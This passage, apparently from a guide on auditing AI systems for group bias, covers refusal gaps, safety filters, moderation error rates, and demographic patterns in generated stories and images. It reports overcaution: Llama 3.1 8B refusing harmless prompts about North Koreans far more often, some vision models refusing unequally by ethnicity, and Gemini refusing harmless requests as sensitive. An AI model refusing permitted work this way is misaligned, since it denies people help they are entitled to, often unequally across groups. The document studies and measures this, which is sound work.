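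We found no 2026 study that compares groups with a commercial assistant's filter on and off, so deployers will probably have to measure this themselves.

### Counting refusals

Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring the answers, which can hide differences in how often a model refuses prompts about different groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Gemma 3 and Mistral answered every time. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts asked what action to take, for example on a request for housing assistance, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

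Even with the refusals put back, none of the seven bias-scoring tools the researchers tried identified the gap in refusals. A polite refusal contains no biased words, so most tools that could tell biased from unbiased text rated it as clean. With one word list, the bias score for North Koreans was 2.16 times the score for Americans without the refusals and 1.95 times with them. Including the refusals therefore made North Koreans, whom Llama refused more often, look better treated. Refusals did change the score from another word list, but only because the list contained the word "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

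Even finding the refusals requires care. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that Llama had written with a curly one, all of them about North Koreans. Missing them lowered the measured ratio between the groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

Weakened answers need to be counted separately from refusals because they may affect a different group. In the first set, 28 of the 160 non-refusals about Americans began with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. The samples are small, and Llama may have refused because of international sanctions rather than prejudice, so the study is more useful for its lessons on measurement than for its estimate of bias.

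Averages over several models can hide a refusal gap too. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL's refusal rate ranged from 35.4% for Black people to 50.8% for Asian people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

### A test with the filter on and off

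The test needs both harmless and harmful prompts, matched across groups. The harmless prompts should resemble real use, such as asking a career-advice assistant for help with a cover letter that mentions a religious students' society. A version that mentions no group shows how often the product refuses the task anyway. The harmful prompts should ask for the same abuse of each group, and some should describe the group without naming it.

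A tester can measure the filter's effect by saving the model's answers with the filter off, then passing the same prompts and answers through the filter. This is better than running the model once with the filter on and once with it off, which would mix the filter's effect with random variation. If the provider doesn't allow saved answers to be passed through the filter, the tester can run each setting several times and use the service's logs to separate the filter's blocks from the model's refusals.

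Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts for each group and gets these counts:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts the model refused | 30 | 30 |
| Further harmless prompts the filter blocked | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful prompts for which the model wrote abuse | 100 | 40 |
| Abusive answers the filter caught | 50 | 30 |

Without the filter, the model refuses 3% of harmless requests for both groups. With it, 5% of harmless requests are refused or blocked for A and 9% for B, so the filter causes the whole 4-point gap. The filter also reduces missed harm from 10% to 5% for A and from 4% to 1% for B. Group B is better protected from abuse but gets worse service. If all the other harmful prompts were refused or blocked, the combined rate across harmful and harmless prompts would be 50% for A and 54% for B. That rate would not show that A has more missed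 harm or that B loses more harmless requests.

Weakened answers, which add disclaimers, omit details or ask for information the user has already given, belong in a separate row. People should label at least a sample of the weakened answers and a sample of the harmful ones, since automatic graders give conflicting labels for these.

A small test may find too little missed harm to compare groups. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is higher than most of the group rates Al Hasan and Biswas found in Llama models. The tester can add more difficult prompts or report only an upper limit on each group's rate.

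Finally, the tester should check what the product does after a block. A chatbot user can rephrase the question, but a résumé screener might treat a blocked application as a rejection. In that case, the tester should count the block as a rejection when measuring the outcome gap.

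## Testing a content moderation system

In content moderation, a platform uses models similar to safety filters to decide whether posts that people write for each other may stay online. A wrong removal silences the author, and a missed violation exposes the people the post attacks. The platform makes several choices around the model:

| Setting | How it can change a decision |
|---|---|
| Policy text in the prompt | It may ban every slur or allow a group's own use of one |
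| Label set | The platform may delete posts labelled "porn" but only hide those labelled "sexual" |
| Assigned role or viewpoint | It may make the model stricter about attacks on one side |
| Examples | Past decisions guide the model, including mistaken ones |
| Surrounding conversation | The same reply can be an insult or a joke between friends |
| Language | Classifiers often make more errors outside English |
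| Removal threshold | The platform removes posts that score above it |

### Error rates by group

For each group g, a tester needs two rates:

false positive rate(g) = acceptable posts removed / all acceptable posts

false negative rate(g) = violating posts kept / all violating posts

An audit can group posts by who wrote them or by the people they mention, and the auditors should report which they used. Grouping posts by the people they mention can't show whose posts the platform removes.

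Suppose a platform raises its removal threshold from a risk score of 0.7 to 0.9, with these false positive rates:

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 point | 3 |

Raising the removal threshold cuts wrongful removals per 10,000 harmless posts from 200 to 50 for group A and from 400 to 150 for group B. The difference has halved, but a harmless post from B is now three times as likely to be removed as one from A, up from twice. As with hiring cut-offs, the difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions, so testers should report both groups' rates. The four-fifths rule does not flag this disparity when applied to the posts that stay up, because the ratio is 0.98 at the lower threshold and 0.99 at the higher one. The higher threshold also leaves more abuse online, possibly more against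 one group than another, and testers can detect this only from the false negative rates.

Small false positive rates matter because most posts are harmless. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, reviewed 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged only 2.7% unsafe under its policy. Gemini 3.5, the best model they tested, caught about two thirds of the unsafe posts, but 45% of the posts it flagged were acceptable. These figures imply a false positive rate of only about 1.5%. The share of unsafe posts it caught is a rough estimate because the sample contained fewer than 30 of them.

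### Thresholds in commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, researchers sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. The table compares four of them on two datasets. The hostility in ToxiGen is mostly implicit, while HateXplain has short, explicit posts by people. (OpenAI's published error rates on ToxiGen don't match its published accuracy, so the table omits it.)

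| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |

Every service missed more hate speech among the implicit texts and flagged more harmless text among the explicit ones. If one group mostly faces coded attacks and another mostly faces slurs, a single threshold will protect the two groups unequally.

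A poor result can come from the threshold even when the scores are good. On ToxiGen, a random hateful text scored higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time with Perspective and 65% of the time with Google's service. Perspective separated the two much better, but it still missed three quarters of the hateful texts, and a lower threshold would have caught more. Of the five providers, only Perspective's gave deployers much guidance on choosing a threshold.

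Averages also hid extreme results for single groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of those texts were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Providers may have updated these services since 2024, and Perspective is closing. A platform that has to switch services will get different scores and a different cut-off, as Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups from templates such as "All [group] are …" and gave them to seven systems without defining hate speech. The same hostile sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 on OpenAI's.

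Those two averages are less comparable than they look, because the same score means different things in the two services. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the outputs that Mistral's service flags text above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags text above 0.40. A text that scores 0.5 on both would be removed under OpenAI's service but not under Mistral's, so testers should compare which texts each service would remove instead of comparing scores.

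In general chat models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the score at which the verdict changed from "no" to "yes" also varied by group. A platform that asks such a model for a score and applies its own cut-off could therefore get a different gap between groups from one that asks for a verdict. The models are old and the sentences artificial, but testers can easily repeat the check by requesting both a score and a verdict.

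### The policy in the prompt

Platforms can now put their rules into a model's prompt. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long and Meta's is about 26,000, so a deployer has to decide how much to include. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models four versions of Bluesky's policy: short label descriptions alone, descriptions with the principles behind them, descriptions with detailed rules and exceptions, and all three. With descriptions alone, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. F1 is a score that penalises both wrongful removals and missed violations.

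The study didn't measure errors by group. Exceptions for news reporting or artistic nudity, for example, could help some groups of authors more than others, so a deployer who shortens a policy to save money should recheck both error rates for each group.

Examples can replace detailed rules, but they may change how strict the model is. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 ten typical flagged posts per label, it caught 92% of the violations among the random posts, up from 67% with the full written policy. The share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%. The examples were past decisions by Bluesky, and reviewers judged about 16% of a sample of such flagged posts to be safe. Choosing the examples most similar to each new post made the models flag too many posts, often as "rude". *Case as Judge* (2026) bases the decision on a vote among similar past cases, because small changes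 in policy wording can alter verdicts on unchanged posts. Voting removes that source of instability but could repeat any bias in the earlier decisions.

Some moderation models learn one set of rules in training and adapt poorly to another. Using its own rules, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, none of which reviewers considered unsafe. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it flagged 4.5%. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it was built from, flagged 2.0% with the same policy.

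OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a platform supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking and about 32% for the models OpenAI built the two versions from. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a mistake on any one policy counts as a failure. With ten policies, for example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

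OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. The report contains no moderation error rates by group, and its only fairness test is BBQ, the question-answering benchmark. A platform would therefore have to measure those error rates itself, using its own policy.

### Political and demographic roles

A prompt may also tell the model whose viewpoint to take, such as that of a moderator for a particular community. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested this with six downloadable models in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They had each model answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented people, selected 400 of the most extreme roles, and then had the models moderate content in those roles.

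Overall accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5 32B, for instance, classified 80.8% of texts correctly without a role and 81.3% with one. But when the researchers turned to 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all labelled as hateful, the role affected which attacks the models recognised:

| Model and target of the attack | Flagged in a left-wing role | Flagged in a right-wing role |
|---|---|---|
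| Llama 3.1 8B, left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

A left-wing role made the small model flag more attacks, regardless of the target. Each role made the large model flag more attacks on that role's own side. With the right-wing role, Llama 3.1 70B missed 59% of attacks on left-wingers and 24% of attacks on right-wingers. The posts about the two sides differ, so it is safer to compare how different roles handle attacks on the same target.

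An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that political roles had minimal effect in a test of one model on one task involving images. The later study found the clearest differences when it analyzed attacks on each political group separately. Civelli and colleagues chose extreme roles to make differences visible, so a mild role would probably matter less. All 688 posts counted as hateful, so this part of the experiment can't show whether the roles caused unequal false positives.

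Testing the effect of a role requires a neutral control, as it does with stored memories. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that gave the model an age, gender or race with placebo prompts, such as one saying that the annotator lives in house number 5. They found notable effects of gender, race and age on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, although earlier studies had found none. A platform can use the same placebo to check whether the role it gives its moderator affects the moderator's decisions.

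### Reclaimed words and dialect

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group among themselves, as a sign of pride or friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether four moderation models, four general models and Perspective recognise this use. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, one each against Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

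Agreement, measured with *Cohen's kappa* (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every model scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

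Part of the disagreement may come from the test itself. The researchers told annotators to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models no surrounding context. Some moderation models also can't answer "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so the researchers counted any "unsafe" verdict as "derogatory", even though a post can use a reclaimed word and break another rule. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it for conversations with assistants. These problems make it hard to judge what the models understand, but a platform that removed whatever WildGuard flagged would still remove all of the reclaimed posts.

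Telling the model who is speaking might help but could also introduce a new bias. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding explicit and implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts changed some hate speech verdicts. The share of changed verdicts varied by ethnicity and was smaller in larger models. Tests of speaker information should therefore include both posts that reclaim slurs and abusive posts, to see whether the information improves decisions or just makes the model more lenient towards some speakers.

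Systems also differ in whether they always treat a slur as a violation. When Fasching and Lelkes put slurs against Black people into otherwise positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service gave average scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Either result could be correct under some policy, but the prompt didn't specify a policy.

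Reclaimed words and dialect account for only some of the harmless text that filters flag. In *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers coded the likely reasons for a sample of 928 false positives. Depending on the service, reclaimed words made up 0% to 10% of the codes, dialect 1% to 7%, and *counter-speech*, which quotes or answers hate in order to oppose it, 6% to 9%. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27%. A test set needs enough examples of all four kinds to report results for each separately.

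### Disagreement about the right answer

To measure a false positive rate, someone has to decide which posts are acceptable, and people disagree about that. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that human judgements of hate speech depend on annotators' backgrounds and group membership, while models' biases reflect their training. A difference in false positive rates between groups may therefore come from the reference labels.

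A few wrong labels are enough. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1% of truly acceptable posts in both groups and correctly removes 80% of violations. If annotators mistakenly label some violations about group B as acceptable, so that these make up 3% of B's "acceptable" posts, the measured false positive rate for B is

0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 80% ≈ 3.4%

The apparent gap of 2.4 points comes entirely from errors in the labels, and errors of this size are realistic. *Lost in Moderation* reread its sample of false positives and classified 2% to 13% as hateful after all, and another 9% to 17% as uncertain.

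People who disagree about the cause of a gap would expect different results from further tests:

| Position | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is biased | Change only the group named in each post | Removals change consistently in one direction |
| The annotators are biased | Have people inside and outside the group relabel the same posts | The gap shrinks or disappears under one set of labels |
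| The posts are ambiguous | Measure the gap separately where annotators agree and where they split | The gap appears mainly in split cases |
| The policy causes the gap | Have trained moderators apply the written policy without the model | Their decisions show the same gap |

More than one position can be true. *Lost in Moderation* used the test in the first row, which needs no reference labels, with 34 pairs of identity terms. Replacing a majority term with a minority one generally raised the hate score, most strongly for terms such as "gay". This is evidence that the labels don't explain all of the apparent bias, but swapping terms doesn't show whether the original post should stay up. It also works badly for reclaimed words, whose meaning depends on the group.

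More careful labelling won't settle every case. Majumdar and colleagues had two reviewers choose the better decision wherever Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave different decisions under the same policy. Agreement between the reviewers was only fair (kappa 0.27). When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the reviewers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. For such posts, a tester can report the gap under each group of annotators' labels instead of taking a majority vote. The platform must then decide openly which group's reading its policy follows.

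### Changing one policy sentence at a time

A platform that removes too many reclaimed uses could add an exception for them. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma, a Google model that scores a text against a written policy, by appending a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

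Chance and Chang conclude that the sentence made the model more lenient overall without helping it tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Scores fell more for reclaimed posts, but this could be because derogatory posts already scored close to 1, where the same shift towards leniency would lower scores less. Comparing the new policy with the old one at a higher threshold would help to show whether the model became better at telling the two uses apart.

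To run that comparison, a tester first needs a fixed set of posts for each group, both acceptable and violating, including the difficult kinds described above. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 0.5% and 1.5% takes roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.01² ≈ 1,550 acceptable posts per group

The tester keeps the labels, threshold, examples and model version fixed. They run the posts several times under the current policy to measure how much the decisions vary by chance, then add or edit one sentence in the policy and run the same posts again. To control for wording, they also test a version that only paraphrases an existing sentence. Because the model judges the same posts under each policy, the tester can analyse the changed decisions as matched pairs.

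The results might look like this:

| Version | Acceptable posts removed, A / B | Violations kept, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2.0% / 4.0% | 10% / 10% |
| Old policy, higher threshold | 1.5% / 3.0% | 13% / 13% |
| New sentence, original threshold | 1.9% / 2.6% | 10.5% / 11% |

With equal numbers of posts from each group, the last two versions remove the same number of acceptable posts. But the new sentence leaves fewer violations online and narrows the gap to 0.7 points, so it does more than make the model more lenient. If its results had matched those in the row above, the platform could have got the same effect by moving the threshold.

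After deciding whether to keep the sentence, the tester moves on to the next one. Sentences can interact, so the tester should also test the finished policy as a whole. This test should use posts that nobody used while editing, because repeated changes can fit the policy to the test set. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool that lets policy writers add new failures to their test set as they revise a moderation prompt. These failures can help the tester find the next sentence to change, but they should go into a separate set so that the error rates before and after an edit cover the same posts.

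## Testing stories, scripts and images

When a user asks for a story about a surgeon without specifying gender, either choice is acceptable, so a reviewer can't mark a single story wrong for that choice as they could a platform's decision to remove a post. But if the surgeon is a man in 199 of 200 stories, the product has a pattern that no single story reveals. Testers of creative products therefore send the same request many times and count the characters' names, genders, ethnicities, roles and fates. To judge the resulting distribution, they need a *reference distribution*, the shares they would consider appropriate.

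### Choosing a reference distribution

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create a CEO in the United States 30 times. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. The size of the excess depends on the reference:

| Reference | Share of women | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Every category should appear equally often |
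| Population | 49.8% | Every resident counts equally |
| Workforce | 33.0% | Fiction should match the people who hold the job now |
| User's request | Whatever the user specified | The user decides |

If the user specifies a gender or ethnicity, the test is whether the product followed the request. For open requests, Zheng and colleagues favour population shares as the target. They argue that a prompt naming a country refers to its public, whose members have an equal claim to appear. Workforce shares reflect barriers to education and promotion, so Zheng and colleagues would use these only for purposes such as simulating a workforce or reconstructing history. If each category instead gets an equal share, the targets depend on how the categories are defined. With four ethnic categories, one of them Asian, the target for Asian characters is 25%. Splitting that category into East Asian and South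 Asian raises the target to 40%, although the population hasn't changed.

Population shares have problems too. A story set in one country may be for readers in another, and a group that makes up 1% of the population would be missing from a set of 200 stories 13% of the time even if each group's chance of appearing in a story matched its population share. A children's publisher might prefer a guaranteed minimum for small groups, but it would then have to decide which groups qualify and whose share shrinks. Zheng and colleagues accept that other references can be justified and that there may be no single correct one.

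For gender, equal shares and population shares are nearly the same, but for race, religion and sexual orientation they can differ widely. The researchers collected 51,840 outputs covering six roles in 12 places and measured their distance from each reference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no category in common). The models' average distances were 0.51 to 0.61 from population shares and 0.46 to 0.56 from equal shares. For individual combinations of place, role and format, switching the reference raised or lowered the distance by about 0.3 on average. The prompts told the models to state each character's race, religion and sexual orientation, so these figures don't show what the models would write without that instruction.

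### Two hundred stories about a surgeon

Suppose a tester requests a short story about a surgeon 200 times, each time in a new conversation. The surgeon is a woman in 130 stories, a man in 60 and of no stated gender in 10. Women make up 68% of the 190 surgeons whose gender is stated, with a 95% interval of 62% to 75%. If women are half of the country's residents and 30% of its surgeons, that 68% is 18 points above their share of the population and 38 points above their share of surgeons. The tester should report the other ten stories separately, because a model can also leave a group out by not stating gender.

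The tester needs to decide how to count gender and ethnicity before starting. Pronouns usually show gender, but guessing ethnicity from a name would build the tester's own stereotypes into the result. Zheng and colleagues counted only what the text stated explicitly.

A balanced distribution can still be monotonous. Suppose the surgeon is called Elena in 60 stories and Marcus in 40, and the other 100 surgeons all have different names. If cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the total, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is

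Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)] = (60 × 59 + 40 × 39) / (200 × 199) ≈ 12.8%

The tester should count the characters' fates separately. If the surgeon makes a fatal mistake in 39 of the 130 stories about women (30%) and 9 of the 60 about men (15%), the gap is 15 points, with an interval of about 3 to 27. This comparison is between the two groups, so it needs no outside reference. But the model chose each surgeon's gender and may have chosen it together with the plot, so the tester should follow up with matched requests for "a female surgeon" and "a male surgeon". *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) uses this design for children's stories, replacing "daughter" with "son" in the parent's request while keeping the model, the narrator's role and the country the same.

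### Default characters

When language models write stories about people at work, the main character is often a woman. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations, at default settings. Women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of the main characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only five. GPT-2 XL, which predates modern post-training, wrote about men 82% of the time. The researchers suspect that post-training caused the reversal, although the newer models differ from GPT-2 XL in many other ways.

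The stereotypes persisted despite the excess of women. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by their share of men in the stories and compared this order with two others, one based on people's ratings of how male each job seems and one on US labour data. In all ten models, the stories agreed more closely with the ratings, by 0.03 to 0.12 on Kendall's tau. The difference is small and may arise partly because the labour data merge some jobs that the ratings separate, such as writer and author. Both orders matched the stories fairly well. A tester who pooled all occupations would find that women are overrepresented but miss that their share still varies with the stereotype.

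Animal characters have the opposite default. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. The animal was male in 40.6% of them and female in 2.2%. In the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. More than half of the female characters were cats.

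The researchers compared these results with 1,327 people's continuations of nearly the same story, always with a river as the destination. The fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories:

| Writer | Male | Female | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| Models | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |

The models avoided gender more often than people did, which cut the share of female characters by about four fifths but the share of male characters by only a fifth. The people were self-selected readers of a data journalism site. Finkley and colleagues conclude that neutrality can erase women from fiction. They suspect that developers encourage neutrality to avoid bias, but this is a guess. Defaults also differ between models from the same company. GPT-4o made the animal male in 40.2% of stories, and the newer GPT-5.1 did so in 65.2%.

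### Prompts and temperature

A user tired of the same characters might ask for something less clichéd. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested such requests as part of an experiment with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in every language when no countermeasure was used. Leo accounted for 16.6% of named characters in the French stories, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register.

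| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | English-language characters with a real registered first name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 52% |
| Request to avoid clichéd names | No significant change | 46% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | About 1.6% | 20% |
| Separate naming step with a running count | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban reduced repetition a lot, but the models began repeating other names, many of them invented. Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. In the last method, the model writes the story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names. A program counts the names used in earlier stories and avoids any that already make up 2% of characters. This more than triples the number of tokens. The method works because the program has a record of the other stories, whereas a model normally receives only the current request. A similar counter could track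 gender or ethnicity, though Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested only names.

A prompt that requests several stories at once can ask for balance across them. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) used a prompt for 24 stories with equal proportions of genders and ethnicities. An app that writes one story per request can't use that instruction. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that character traits in the prompt also affect bias. In about 150,000 children's stories from five models, gender bias was lower when the prompt gave the character stereotypical traits than when it was neutral, whichever gender the traits suggested. Testing only with bare prompts may therefore overestimate the bias that detailed prompts produce.

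Raising the temperature does little to vary the characters and stories a model writes. It made no substantial difference to the animals' gender in Finkley and colleagues' experiment, which tried up to three temperatures per model. In *The Paradox of Stochasticity* (2025), 68% of invented people were called John or Jane, and these names stayed dominant from temperature 0 to 1. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found slightly more varied names, styles and tones at higher temperatures in one small model, but hardly any change in genre.

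The likely reason is that post-training leaves too much probability on the model's first choice. If a model gives one name a 99% probability and another 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 increases the second name's chance only to about 2.5%. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) supports this explanation. Temperature noticeably affected only the model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training. Telling models to avoid earlier stories also did little to vary the new ones.

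### Hidden prompt rewriting and the Gemini case

A product can also change the request before the model receives it. In *prompt rewriting*, software or a language model adds details to the user's words, usually without showing the user. A user who types "a doctor" may get a picture based on "a South Asian woman working as a doctor in a bright clinic". The added words can make a series of pictures more varied, but they can also contradict what the user meant.

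In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse to show white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google paused images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Many observers suspected that Gemini had added words about ethnicity and gender to users' prompts.

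Google's explanation neither confirms nor rules this out. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, writes that the company had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but doesn't describe how it did this. Raghavan names two faults. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

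A test of open requests alone would have missed both faults, and might even have rated Gemini highly for variety. The test needs several kinds of request:

| Request | Suitable result | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| "A football player" | A range of people over many images | Distance from the reference distribution |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | A white veterinarian every time | Images that ignore the request |
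| "A German soldier in 1943" | People who fit the time and place | Historically implausible images |
| The same request for each ethnicity | An image every time | Refusals for each group |

Google promised extensive testing before it would let users generate images of people again. It restored the feature that August, at first only for paying subscribers.

Current products still rewrite prompts. *VideoGen Model 1* (2026) describes a video generator with a "writers' room", in which Claude Opus 5.5 develops concepts and scripts from open-ended prompts and GPT-6.1 criticises them. A detailed text prompt for a single clip goes straight to a rewriter. A tester should include both short and detailed prompts, because a different part of the product may choose the characters in each case. If the operator can supply the rewritten prompts, the tester should count how often each group appears in them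 as well as in the finished videos. A group missing from the scripts will probably be missing from the videos too.

### System prompts in image generators

In many recent image generators, a language model interprets the user's words under a built-in system prompt and passes the result to the part that draws the image. The result is sometimes a rewritten prompt, but often it is only an internal numerical representation, which the user can't inspect. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tested whether this step adds stereotypes.

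They wrote 1,024 prompts, 256 at each of four levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Occupation | "A botanist" |
| With one attribute | "An Asian botanist" |
| With an activity | "An Asian botanist is listening to music" |
| Expanded | A long description written by a language model |

Eight image models each generated ten images per prompt. Another model classified the people shown by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out any attribute the prompt had specified. The bias score is 0 if all categories appear equally often and 1 if everyone falls into a single category. The four image models with a language model had higher average scores than the four without one, but the order depended somewhat on which model did the classifying. With GPT-4o as the classifier, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no language model, scored higher (0.886) than SANA1.5, which has one (0.859).

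To see what the system prompt contributed, Park and colleagues removed it and had the language model turn its internal representation back into text. Without the system prompt, this text contained far fewer gendered words. The pictures changed much less:

| System prompt | Bias score, Qwen-Image | Bias score, SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| None | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Rewritten by FairPro | 0.844 | 0.790 |

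Removing the system prompt lowered the scores by only about 0.01, so most of the bias must come from elsewhere, such as the language model or the image generator. The system prompt is still a useful place to intervene. The researchers' method, FairPro, gives the built-in language model the user's prompt and asks it which stereotypes it might fall back on. The language model then writes a new system prompt for that request, with instructions to keep everything the user specified and encourage variety in the rest, and uses it to interpret the user's prompt. FairPro needs no retraining and added 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA1.5's.

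A general fairness instruction, written without access to the user's prompt, worsened the score on the occupation prompts, raising it from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. Rewriting the user's prompt instead of the system prompt had little effect on either model's score.

The scores are hard to convert into proportions of men and women in the images, partly because the reference gives equal shares to three genders. By the usual formula for such a score, an even split between men and women would still get 0.5. SANA1.5's gender score fell from 0.906 to 0.771 with FairPro, which would correspond to the images for a typical prompt going from about 94% one gender to about 84%, still far from balanced. Age improved least. When the researchers used only adult age categories, Qwen-Image's score was almost unchanged, at 0.727 with FairPro and 0.728 without it. Park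 and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares are a simple reference and that the right one depends on context.

All the prompts start from present-day occupations, so the experiment can't show whether FairPro would avoid Gemini's mistake with historical scenes. A deployer who wants to use FairPro should add such scenes to the test.

### Filters applied to fiction

A safety filter can remove stories after the model has written them. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, tested this with the first seasons of 100 popular television shows. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from 3,309 plot summaries, and passed the results through OpenAI's moderation service, along with 81 real scripts:

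| Material | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Real scripts | 69.1% |
| Real scripts rated TV-PG (unsuitable for younger children) | 50% |
| Real scripts rated TV-14 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 scripts | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 scripts | 17.2% |

The service flagged scripts mainly for violence. It flagged more than 45% of the generated scripts for each of *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, the shows with the highest rates. For GPT-3.5 scripts, a regression on age rating and genre linked drama with a 26-point higher chance of a flag, animation with 25 points, science fiction with 23, horror with 22 and crime with 17. It linked mystery with an 8-point lower chance.

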